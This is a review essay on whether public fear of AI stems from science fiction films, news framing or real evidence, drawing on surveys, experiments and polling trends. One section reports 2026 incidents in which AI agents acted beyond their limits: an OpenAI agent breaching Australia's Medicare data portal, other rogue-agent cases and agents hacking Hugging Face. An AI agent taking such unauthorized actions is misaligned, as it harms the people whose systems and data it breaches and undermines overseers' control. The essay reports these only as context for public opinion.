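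*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found that, among 379 older adults with an average age of 66, those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about real ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if films cultivated fear. The films they recalled most often included *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *WALL-E*, according to Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots*. One of the researchers told Mental Floss, in *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, that it made no difference what the film robots were like.

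Familiarity may explain this, since a robot that someone has laughed at or cheered for is less strange. It is just as possible that people who are comfortable with machines pay more attention to them in films and remember them better. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The survey by Nader and colleagues separates exposure to entertainment from belief in it. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. But 24% of those who found on-screen AI realistic thought it could, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The people who found it realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future, and less likely to expect it to replace jobs or carry out surveillance. Believing the films seems to go with big expectations of many kinds, including romantic relationships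 between people and machines.

However, a nationally representative survey of 1,541 people, conducted some years before ChatGPT, found that about 26% reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, and that exposure to science fiction predicted that fear. This result deserves weight because the survey measured fear itself, while Brewer and colleagues measured support for a technology. Someone can be afraid of AI and still want the government to fund research on it. But the result is a correlation at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the fear or the exposure to science fiction came first.

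Frequent viewers of science fiction can also be more enthusiastic about technologies whose portrayal in the genre is mixed at best. In February 2024, the survey firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, which means making other planets fit to live on. Frequent viewers were more in favour of mind uploading, although the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds being enslaved and tortured. People who felt more absorbed while watching were more supportive of terraforming, which is consistent with narrative transportation. However, people who seldom watched science fiction were counted as not absorbed at all, so the measure of absorption partly reflected how often people watched.

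Pintér's (2026) review of English-language research up to 2025, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, concluded that science fiction gives people shared references for AI and robots, but that its effect on laypeople is complex and depends heavily on context. The evidence fits this conclusion, as one survey found fans more fearful, others found them calmer, and the largest panel found no difference on average.

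### Showing people a film

Experiments with whole films are rare. Appel and colleagues ran one with 56 students, well before ChatGPT was released. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends his robot carer. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science fiction comedy from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly after the film and again about two weeks later.

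In this experiment, the film clearly gave people a firmer idea of what a care robot is, by a full point on a five-point scale, and most of that gain was still there two weeks later. The experiment doesn't quite show that a robot film makes viewers more willing to use robots, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. On a separate five-point scale of willingness to buy or use a care robot, the two groups differed by only .16, which could easily be chance.

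The claim about willingness rests on an indirect path. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each point of clarity was associated with a .38-point stronger feeling that care robots suited the person's own principles, and each point of that feeling was associated with .79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three gives an indirect effect of .30, which was statistically significant. But only the film was randomly assigned. The later links are correlations among the students' answers, and people who already liked robots may have scored high on all of them.

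Appel and colleagues suggest that the overall difference was so small because a clearer idea of a robot carer puts some people off. They also admit that the sample may have been too small. It was, because an experiment with fewer than 30 people in each group will usually miss anything but a large effect. They chose a gentle film and thought that a story about human arrogance and a dangerous machine might well have the opposite effect, so their result doesn't show how *The Terminator* affects viewers.

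*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on how dystopian fiction affects political attitudes. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. Contrary to the common assumption, they didn't lower people's trust in politics or their sense of having a say in it. The experiments didn't measure fear of AI, but they show that fiction can change attitudes and that its effects are hard to predict from its mood.

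Two papers from 2026 tested stories written with AI's help about distant risks. *The As-If Machine*, by Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, describes a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy failure affects them. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, used a scenario about cuts to science funding and a specialist's appointment 14 months away. The other, with 894, used a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these stories with an expert's story on the same subject, and with stories people wrote using the system about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

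The risks felt much closer to people who wrote stories about facing them themselves. The difference was .36 standard deviations for science funding and .38 for satellites compared with the expert's story, and .80 and .90 compared with unrelated writing. Opinions about satellite policy also shifted, by .54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and .67 compared with unrelated writing. There was less effect on opinions about science funding, which shifted by .16 compared with the expert's story and by a statistically insignificant .10 compared with unrelated writing.

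The personal stories also had more effect on people who knew little about the subject, most clearly for science funding. If the same holds for AI, another film about a rogue machine should have the least effect on people who have already seen many. However, neither topic was AI risk, and writing about one's own commute differs from watching a film.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters from the year 2050 about the climate. They felt more empathy for the people living then, but the researchers could detect no change in their support for climate policy or in what they gave to related charities. The researchers point out that a single reading is limited exposure. Still, the result shows that a story can affect people's feelings without changing their politics, so evidence that films about AI upset people would not be evidence that the films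 change what people want done about AI.

### Easier to picture than to expect

Films may also have an effect that attitude surveys would miss. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) describe an "imagination gap", in which people can picture a terrible future with AI in detail but have trouble picturing a good one. They interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected.

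Students easily described bad futures, including civil war between people and machines, robot dictatorships and humans with nothing left to do, often drawing on a film. One just answered "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better health care, more security and robots to wash the dishes. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said that it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it.

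The students did not expect the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought film-makers had exaggerated a real problem to make a better story, and that anything like the film version was one or two centuries away. A few had reacted against the films' gloom by becoming more hopeful about AI. This counts against the argument that people get their fear of AI from films, since these students got their images of AI from films but discounted them.

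It is less certain whether films caused the gap. Disasters are easier to describe than contentment in any subject, and even someone who has never seen a film can probably picture a burning city more vividly than a well-run hospital. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group without the films, and they acknowledge that their sample of 60 young people at universities in one city doesn't represent the public.

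Overall, students relied less on films in the second round of interviews than in the first, and ChatGPT may be part of the reason. In the first round, most had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, and they often drew mainly on films. By the second, many had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs made the films look silly, while others thought the films now looked less far-fetched.

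The surveys by Sundar and colleagues, Nader and colleagues, and Brewer and colleagues all predate ChatGPT, as do the experiments by Young and Carpenter, Appel and colleagues, and Jones and Paris. Films had less competition in shaping attitudes to AI when these studies were done. If fiction had only a weak effect then, it probably has no stronger one now, but nobody has repeated the measurements to check.

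### When everyone knows the Terminator

Nearly all of this evidence is open to a serious objection. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered how the debate about autonomous weapons would look if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Without such visions, he asked, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?" To find out, a researcher would need to study people who had never come across the idea of such machines, and there are hardly any.

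According to Mental Floss, all 379 older adults whom Sundar and colleagues surveyed named at least one robot film. Of these, 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. Even people who haven't seen the films know the story from jokes, conversation and pictures in news articles. One student told Vicsek and Pinter, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

When researchers compare heavy with light viewers, they compare people with more exposure to science fiction with people who have had less. If a single exposure in childhood, or just hearing the phrase "killer robot" from a friend, were enough to produce the full effect, heavy and light viewers would be equally afraid, and the comparison would miss the effect, however large. The experiment with the film list has the same weakness, because the group without the reminder also knew about the Terminator.

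The objection is sound, so the null results don't prove that fiction is harmless. But it also removes the evidence for the claim that fear comes mainly from films. Films that have affected everyone equally could explain a background level of unease that everybody shares, but they can't explain differences between people, like the party gap in the American polls, or why worry grew in a year when the famous films were decades old.

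The simplest way to learn more would be to show people a film, as Appel and colleagues did, but to compare a frightening film about machines with a friendly one and one without machines. Detecting a modest difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 people in each group. The experiment should ask about particular fears, such as losing a job, losing control, or misuse by governments, and ask again some weeks later to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing mood. It would measure the effect of one more film, so it could still miss the effect of the first one people saw.

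Another approach is to study a technology other than AI that people don't already know from films. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that simulate future technologies and randomly assign people to different versions of them. If the technology is invented, no participant will have seen a film about it, and the experimenter can give half the participants a frightening story. The satellite experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues comes close to this, since few people associate satellite security with a particular film. A strong result would show that stories can create a fear where none existed, but not that they did so for AI. Rahwan and colleagues also concede that experiments on imaginary technology face serious doubts about their validity.

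Researchers could also give a random half of a large sample good reasons to think that films are a poor guide to AI, then ask everyone about their fears. If the fear is based on films, it should be lower in that half. If it is the same in both halves, people either have other reasons for it or are still affected by images from the films. Follow-up questions about their reasons could help to distinguish between these explanations.

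Lastly, a study could follow children from before they first see a murderous robot on screen, or compare places where the stories differ. Hungary would not suit this comparison, because its popular culture is full of the same Hollywood films. Parts of Asia have more distinct traditions, but they also differ from the West in their economies, politics and experience of robots, and a survey would have trouble separating the effects of these differences from the effect of the films.

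## How news coverage presents AI, and what that does to readers

If films explain little of why some people worry about AI and others don't, news coverage is the next possible cause to consider. Someone who grows worried after reading an accurate report about AI has learned something true, so the fear-from-fiction argument gives no reason to discount that worry. But journalists choose what to emphasise, and some use images from films.

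### The same machine in two frames

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular judgement. A journalist can frame a story without getting any facts wrong, by choosing whom to quote and what to put in the headline.

Researchers who study news about technology often look for two frames. The social progress frame presents a technology as a way to improve life, as in the invented headline "Hospital's new AI finds tumours that doctors missed". The Pandora's box frame presents a technology as something that will escape control and do great harm, as in another invented headline, "Engineers admit they may not be able to switch their AI off".

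Brewer and colleagues collected examples from 2020 news coverage. CBS News described doctors and "hi-tech wizards" using AI against the coronavirus, while a New York Times piece raised the prospect of a "malevolent artificial intelligence gone amok".

Many stories fit neither frame. Some are about who controls AI and who answers for it, a theme that can serve opposite purposes. Brewer and colleagues found it in a Washington Post article that gave reasons for funding AI research and in a New York Times article that gave reasons for banning government use of facial recognition. Counting Pandora's box stories can also miss negative coverage, since a report on biased loan decisions may be very critical of AI without describing anything that escapes control.

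### What journalists have written

From 1986 to 2016, optimistic articles about AI in the New York Times were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. Fast and Horvitz (2017) found this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, for which they searched more than three million articles and paid online workers to rate over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Both kinds of article became more common after 2009, when coverage of AI rose steeply.

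The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI also more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. There were only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of three workers saw it. Still, the timing doesn't fit well with the idea that films caused the fear. The newspaper's association of AI with science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common. One of the later articles, from 2009, was about computer scientists debating whether to limit their own research. In the Wall Street Journal, articles about AI risk were a small share of output until 2016 and have been a persistent topic since, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026).

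In 2020, American news coverage of AI was still more hopeful than fearful. Brewer and colleagues read 114 stories about AI, published between March and October by eight American news organisations, and found the social progress frame in 55% and the Pandora's box frame in 33%. Yet the people they surveyed that March were slightly more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box than as progress, so the public had not simply copied the balance of the news. Brewer and colleagues suggest that a wider pessimism about technology may be part of the reason. Films could also contribute, or bad news may be easier to remember.

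In the newest large comparison, North American news coverage was more negative about AI than coverage in other regions, but it was also more negative about most other things. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to classify the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. They also classified 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or by accident (a search for "AI" also turns up Air India). In North America, 41% of those were negative, so coverage there was slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

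Piper and Pearman also looked for cautionary lessons, such as warnings about risk or calls for responsibility. North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to contain one than articles from elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more likely after an adjustment for negative tone. That adjustment may remove too much, because a writer worried about AI will produce a negative article, and adjusting for tone removes the effect of that worry as well as general negativity. English-language articles are also a poor sample of what most people in China or the Middle East read.

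Rogue machines are a minority subject even in news articles about AI's harms. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos found 12,385 articles from six countries that described negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered misuse by people, and 20.0% covered failures and safety problems of AI systems. This last category includes everything from chatbots with weak safeguards to human extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, Americans also ranked misuse above rogue machines.

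When right-leaning American outlets covered safety, they focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote more about systems that don't work well. In the polls of autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, the opposite of what we would expect if people absorbed the fears of their own side's press. The comparison is loose, because the articles are at least two years older than the polls, and Allaham and colleagues supported the contrast between outlets with examples rather than counts.

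A reader's impression of AI also depends on whom the journalist interviewed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were generally cautious and wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when only developers or sellers discussed their own tools. None of these analyses extends to the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, and coverage has probably been more negative since.

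### A sentence, a picture or a whole article

Counting frames cannot show whether they change anyone's mind. For that, researchers give randomly chosen groups different things to read.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a very light form of framing, a sentence or two of text, as part of Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a social progress frame, that some people think AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that, according to some, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences and a fourth read neither. The researchers also showed people pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking robots, or two film villains (Skynet's logo with a Terminator,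 and Ultron from the *Avengers* films), or no picture.

On the same 0-to-4 scale of support for AI, people who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the alarming one averaged 2.41, a statistically significant difference. Neither group differed clearly from the people who read no extra sentence, who averaged 2.50. Pictures alone, including one of the Terminator, had no detectable effect.

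Pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with Alexa and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming one came with the film villains. The gap of .48 is probably an overestimate, because with 16 combinations and about 120 people in each, chance alone would put roughly .29 between the highest and the lowest. But the highest and lowest support both came from combinations in which text and picture matched, as some earlier research on images had suggested, and the overall statistical test for an interaction was also significant.

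A full article has more effect than a sentence. In an experiment in May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words. Half read about the benefits of AI for health, work, public safety and education, and half read about its risks in the same areas. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the effects they expected AI to have on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.40, and the worrying one lowered it by 0.80.

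The worrying article also made readers favour federal regulation more, by .21 points, and agree more strongly, by .31, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The second view is a strict form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before it is proved. The hopeful article changed neither opinion. Bad news therefore seems to affect readers' opinions more than good news does, though the two articles may not have been equally well written.

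The comparison with people who read no article has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not remove equally hasty people from the group without an article. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. The 1.20-point difference between readers of the two articles is more reliable, because the same rule applied to both groups.

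### Warnings matter more than wording

Critics of AI journalism often object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a program "thinks" or "decides". If such language makes readers imagine a machine with a will of its own, it could spread something like the films' picture of AI without mentioning a film. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this language changes readers' opinions.

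The researchers analysed answers from 815 American adults, who had each read seven or eight pages about AI and passed a comprehension test. Four groups read neutral explanations, two about large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and two about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each technology, one group read a version with human-like wording and the other read the same content without it. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

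The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes, including who is to blame for harm, whether people might lose control of AI and whether it will replace workers. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, AI's competence as a teacher.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less trust in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in trust in safety testing 37 times better.

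The first result is also stronger than the second because the questions behind it didn't change. Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for these readers, so they could only compare answers before and after reading. They asked the same question about AI's overall effect on society both times, but they changed the questions about safety testing, which could account for some of the apparent loss of trust. They also changed the questions about losing control of AI, and that result was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether frightening articles make people expect a machine takeover.

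Even so, a few pages of non-fiction alone made people think worse of AI within an hour. The public also encounters such warnings outside experiments, so they are a plausible source of public worry besides films. Their effect doesn't show that the warnings are well founded, since a false but well-written article would presumably have a similar effect.

### Do warnings of extinction hide present harms?

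Some critics accept that the warnings influence readers but object that they focus on the wrong dangers. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay by Hanna and Bender, identifies the real threat as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. On this view, talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting.

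*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not style.

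Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by .28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and .25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms .42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was .11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. People in every group in that experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

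These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. They don't settle the rest of the dispute, which is largely about regulation. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but parliaments have limited time for AI bills and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Researchers would have to track what legislators and editors do after a wave of extinction warnings to find out whether those warnings displace attention to harms such as wrongful arrests.

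### How long the effects last

In all the experiments with sentences, headlines and articles, participants answered the questions in the same sitting as the reading. None of the researchers reported asking them again later, so a drop of .80 points may have lasted less than a day.

The experiments may also underestimate the effect of news on readers. A person reads hundreds of articles about AI in a year, and a change too small to detect after one article could build up. Bingaman and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both leave this possibility open. The closest thing to evidence is the 2020 panel, in which people who followed technology news grew more supportive of AI, though people already warming to AI may have sought out news about it.

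Outside an experiment, readers see both alarming and hopeful coverage. In the study by Bingaman and colleagues, participants who read both sentences averaged 2.55, between the two groups that read only one, although the differences were too small to be sure of. Someone who reads an alarming article and then a hopeful one may end up with about the same view they started with.

### The Terminator as an illustration

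Film images often enter news coverage of AI as illustrations. An editor might put a picture of the Terminator above an article on AI safety that has nothing to do with the film. In an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, images of film villains made no difference by themselves, but support for AI was lowest when they accompanied an alarming text, which is how newspapers tend to use them.

Some people who want the public to take AI risk seriously also object to how news articles illustrate it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has complained that articles about AI risk typically show an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute is concerned about AI systems with unintended goals, which would need only an internet connection, not a body, to cause harm.

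Carpenter heard something similar when she interviewed campaigners against autonomous weapons. She found that most had not taken their concern from fiction, and that they had to work around the films to make their case. Their coalition's name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, does evoke science fiction, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them, as the Budapest students showed. But if the films were persuading the public for them, the campaigners would probably not have found them such a nuisance.

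Pictures of AI can mislead readers without frightening them. AIxDESIGN's *Archival Images of AI Playbook* says the usual glowing brains, humanoid robots and walls of code make AI look mystical and almost godlike, and warns that AI-generated pictures of AI are making this worse. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher points out that people use plenty of AI on their phones every day, while the pictures show an imagined future. The researcher recommends Better Images of AI, a London organisation that commissions alternatives from artists and lets anyone use them for free.

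Experts tend to blame fiction for the stories as well as the pictures. Most of those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction writers' imagination rather than the state of the technology. But when one of them explained why the dangers of very advanced AI are so easy to talk about, they pointed to the "wonderful stories" in non-fiction books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom.

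Several organisations are now trying to change the stories told about AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises researchers and campaigners to talk less about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI for the public good. Google, which has an obvious commercial interest in how the public sees AI, has paid for short films that portray AI more favourably than Hollywood usually does. People who blame fear of AI on fiction argue that films are no evidence about real AI. If they are right, viewers should discount Google's films too.

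## Is public fear a response to fiction or to evidence?

The fear-from-fiction argument depends on three factual claims: that fear of AI is high, that fiction raised it, and that evidence played little part. It also depends on a claim about reasoning, that decision-makers can reasonably discount a fear that arose this way.

Worry about AI is common in the United States, but outright fear is much less so. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens to pick from a list all the feelings they had about advances in AI. Of the respondents, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". Research on viewers offers little support for the claim that fiction raised this worry, though films that everybody knows could have raised it for everybody.

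The claim that public fear responds to evidence is the hardest to test, because people are poor judges of where their own fears come from. A partial test is to check whether fear changes when the news does, as it should if the public is responding to evidence.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out. A change of wording can move an answer as much as a change of mind can, so the useful questions are those that pollsters repeat in the same words. Four American series come close:

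- Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.
- Since April 2023, YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".
- Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts.
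- Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

| Worried answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
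| AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | – | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

The largest change is the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 12 days before Pew's December interviews began, so few people can have used it much by then. Concern in December was still close to its 2021 level. (Pew's 2021 question also included an explanation of what AI programs do, so a one-point difference between those years means nothing.) By the next survey, which ended on 6 August 2023, millions of people had tried ChatGPT and AI was constantly in the news.

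New films about dangerous AI came out in those months, but they probably don't explain the jump. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, opened in January 2023, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain opened in July. Similar stories had appeared for decades without such a jump, and nothing in the experiments with films and stories suggests that one or two more would change the minds of one adult in seven.

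### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

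In Britain, fear of extinction from AI was higher soon after the statement. YouGov (2023) had asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the statement, while no other cause gained. ChatGPT was also released during those last 15 months, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the statement. Britons did not think extinction was any more likely in their own lifetimes than before. They seem to have changed their view of what might cause it, though nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%.

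American polls found no rise in concern after the statement. In April, eight weeks before it, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned about extinction (YouGov, 2023), compared with 43% of 1,989 adults in November (YouGov, 2023). Concern may already have risen by April, after the release of ChatGPT and a March open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the series has no earlier figure for comparison.

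American concern about extinction then fell. In a poll that MarketingProfs summarised, it was 36% at the end of 2024, although AI systems had improved a great deal since the statement. The fall is hard to explain if fear simply follows the evidence. People may take warnings of catastrophe less seriously as months pass without one, and up to a point that is a reasonable response to evidence.

The figure rose again from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which the 6-point rise only just exceeds. The figure of 45% in April 2026 makes the rise more believable.

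The public can look steadily alarmed or changeable, depending on which survey series one picks. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell by 9 points, while Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found mixed views of AI and trends similar to those in its 2022 survey.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

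In 2026 the public learned of real AI systems doing harm on their own. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from November, reports that the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

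The delay matters for reading the polls, because people respond to an incident only after they hear about it. Pew interviewed Americans from 22 to 28 June 2026, the month of the Medicare breach, but the breach can't have influenced their answers. Quinnipiac had also recorded its full 11-point rise in "more harm than good" by March, before most of the 19 cases happened.

In late September, after weeks of warnings about rogue agents, 53% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The incidents had no visible effect on these answers. This may have been the wrong question to ask, since a breach in Australia does little to an American's daily life. In September, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but the poll did not ask about this in March, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

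Timing can rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect, as it does for the Medicare breach and the June figures. It also counts against blaming films from 1984 and 1999 for a rise in fear in 2023, because the films stayed the same while fear changed. But it can't separate causes that arrived together, such as ChatGPT, the news about it and the warnings that followed. It also can't rule out that fiction influenced how people understood these events. Someone who first tried ChatGPT in 2023 may have found it alarming partly because it reminded them of HAL.

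The rise in concern also differs by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that among Americans over 30, most of the increase since 2021 had come by 2023. Among those under 30, concern kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Adults under 30 are the least likely to have grown up with *The Terminator*, and many are looking for a first job. Their worry may be mistaken, but employment explains it better than films do.

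### What using AI does to people's views

Direct experience is one kind of evidence about AI. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested its effect in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. They had some of their 220 participants talk briefly with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and compared them with participants who did not.

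People who talked to the chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more and had a more realistic idea of what it could do. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar uses such as medicine. Their feelings about more abstract or speculative uses didn't change, and neither did their hopes for what AI might do for society. Sensible people would respond in roughly this way, since a pleasant chat is good evidence about a chatbot but not about a superintelligence. But one conversation is not much experience, and Schmidt and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

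Newer evidence, from surveys, again leaves cause and effect uncertain. In June 2025, 51% of Americans who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of all Americans. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI in use but never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

The pattern was reversed for extinction. In April 2023, 63% of frequent AI users told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. At the end of 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 36% overall. As in Quinnipiac's March poll, people who said they knew a lot about AI were more worried. Some of them probably use AI because they expect it to become very powerful, and that expectation can lead to both hope and fear.

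The spread of AI has not reduced concern in the country as a whole, either. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, but Pew's measure of concern barely changed over those two years (Pew Research Center, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good also rose. These totals don't track individuals, so new users may have grown calmer while others grew more worried. Some users also find reasons to worry in the tools themselves. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, and in Pew's survey they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as help it.

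### Experts are calmer than the public

AI experts have the most technical evidence, but on the whole they don't share the public's fear, which suggests that the fear is not a response to that evidence. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement of AI. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 descriptions, so about 25 experts rated each one, which makes the general pattern much more reliable than the gap on any particular item.

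In a Pew comparison that The Next Web (2026) reports, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

This is the best support for the claim that evidence plays little part in public fear, but it has limits. Knowing how a model works doesn't make anyone an authority on the labour market. Experts also have more to gain. Pew found that 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally, against 24% of the public, and both groups could be right about their own prospects. People who think AI is harmful are also less likely to work in the field, so a survey of AI experts leaves out some of the pessimists.

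An expert can also expect AI to do good in most areas and still fear a catastrophe. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, AI experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. That survey is old, but the signatures on the 2023 statement show that the worry persists in the field. Among the public, people who know more about AI aren't reliably less worried either. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT, and people with more education, saw AI as riskier.

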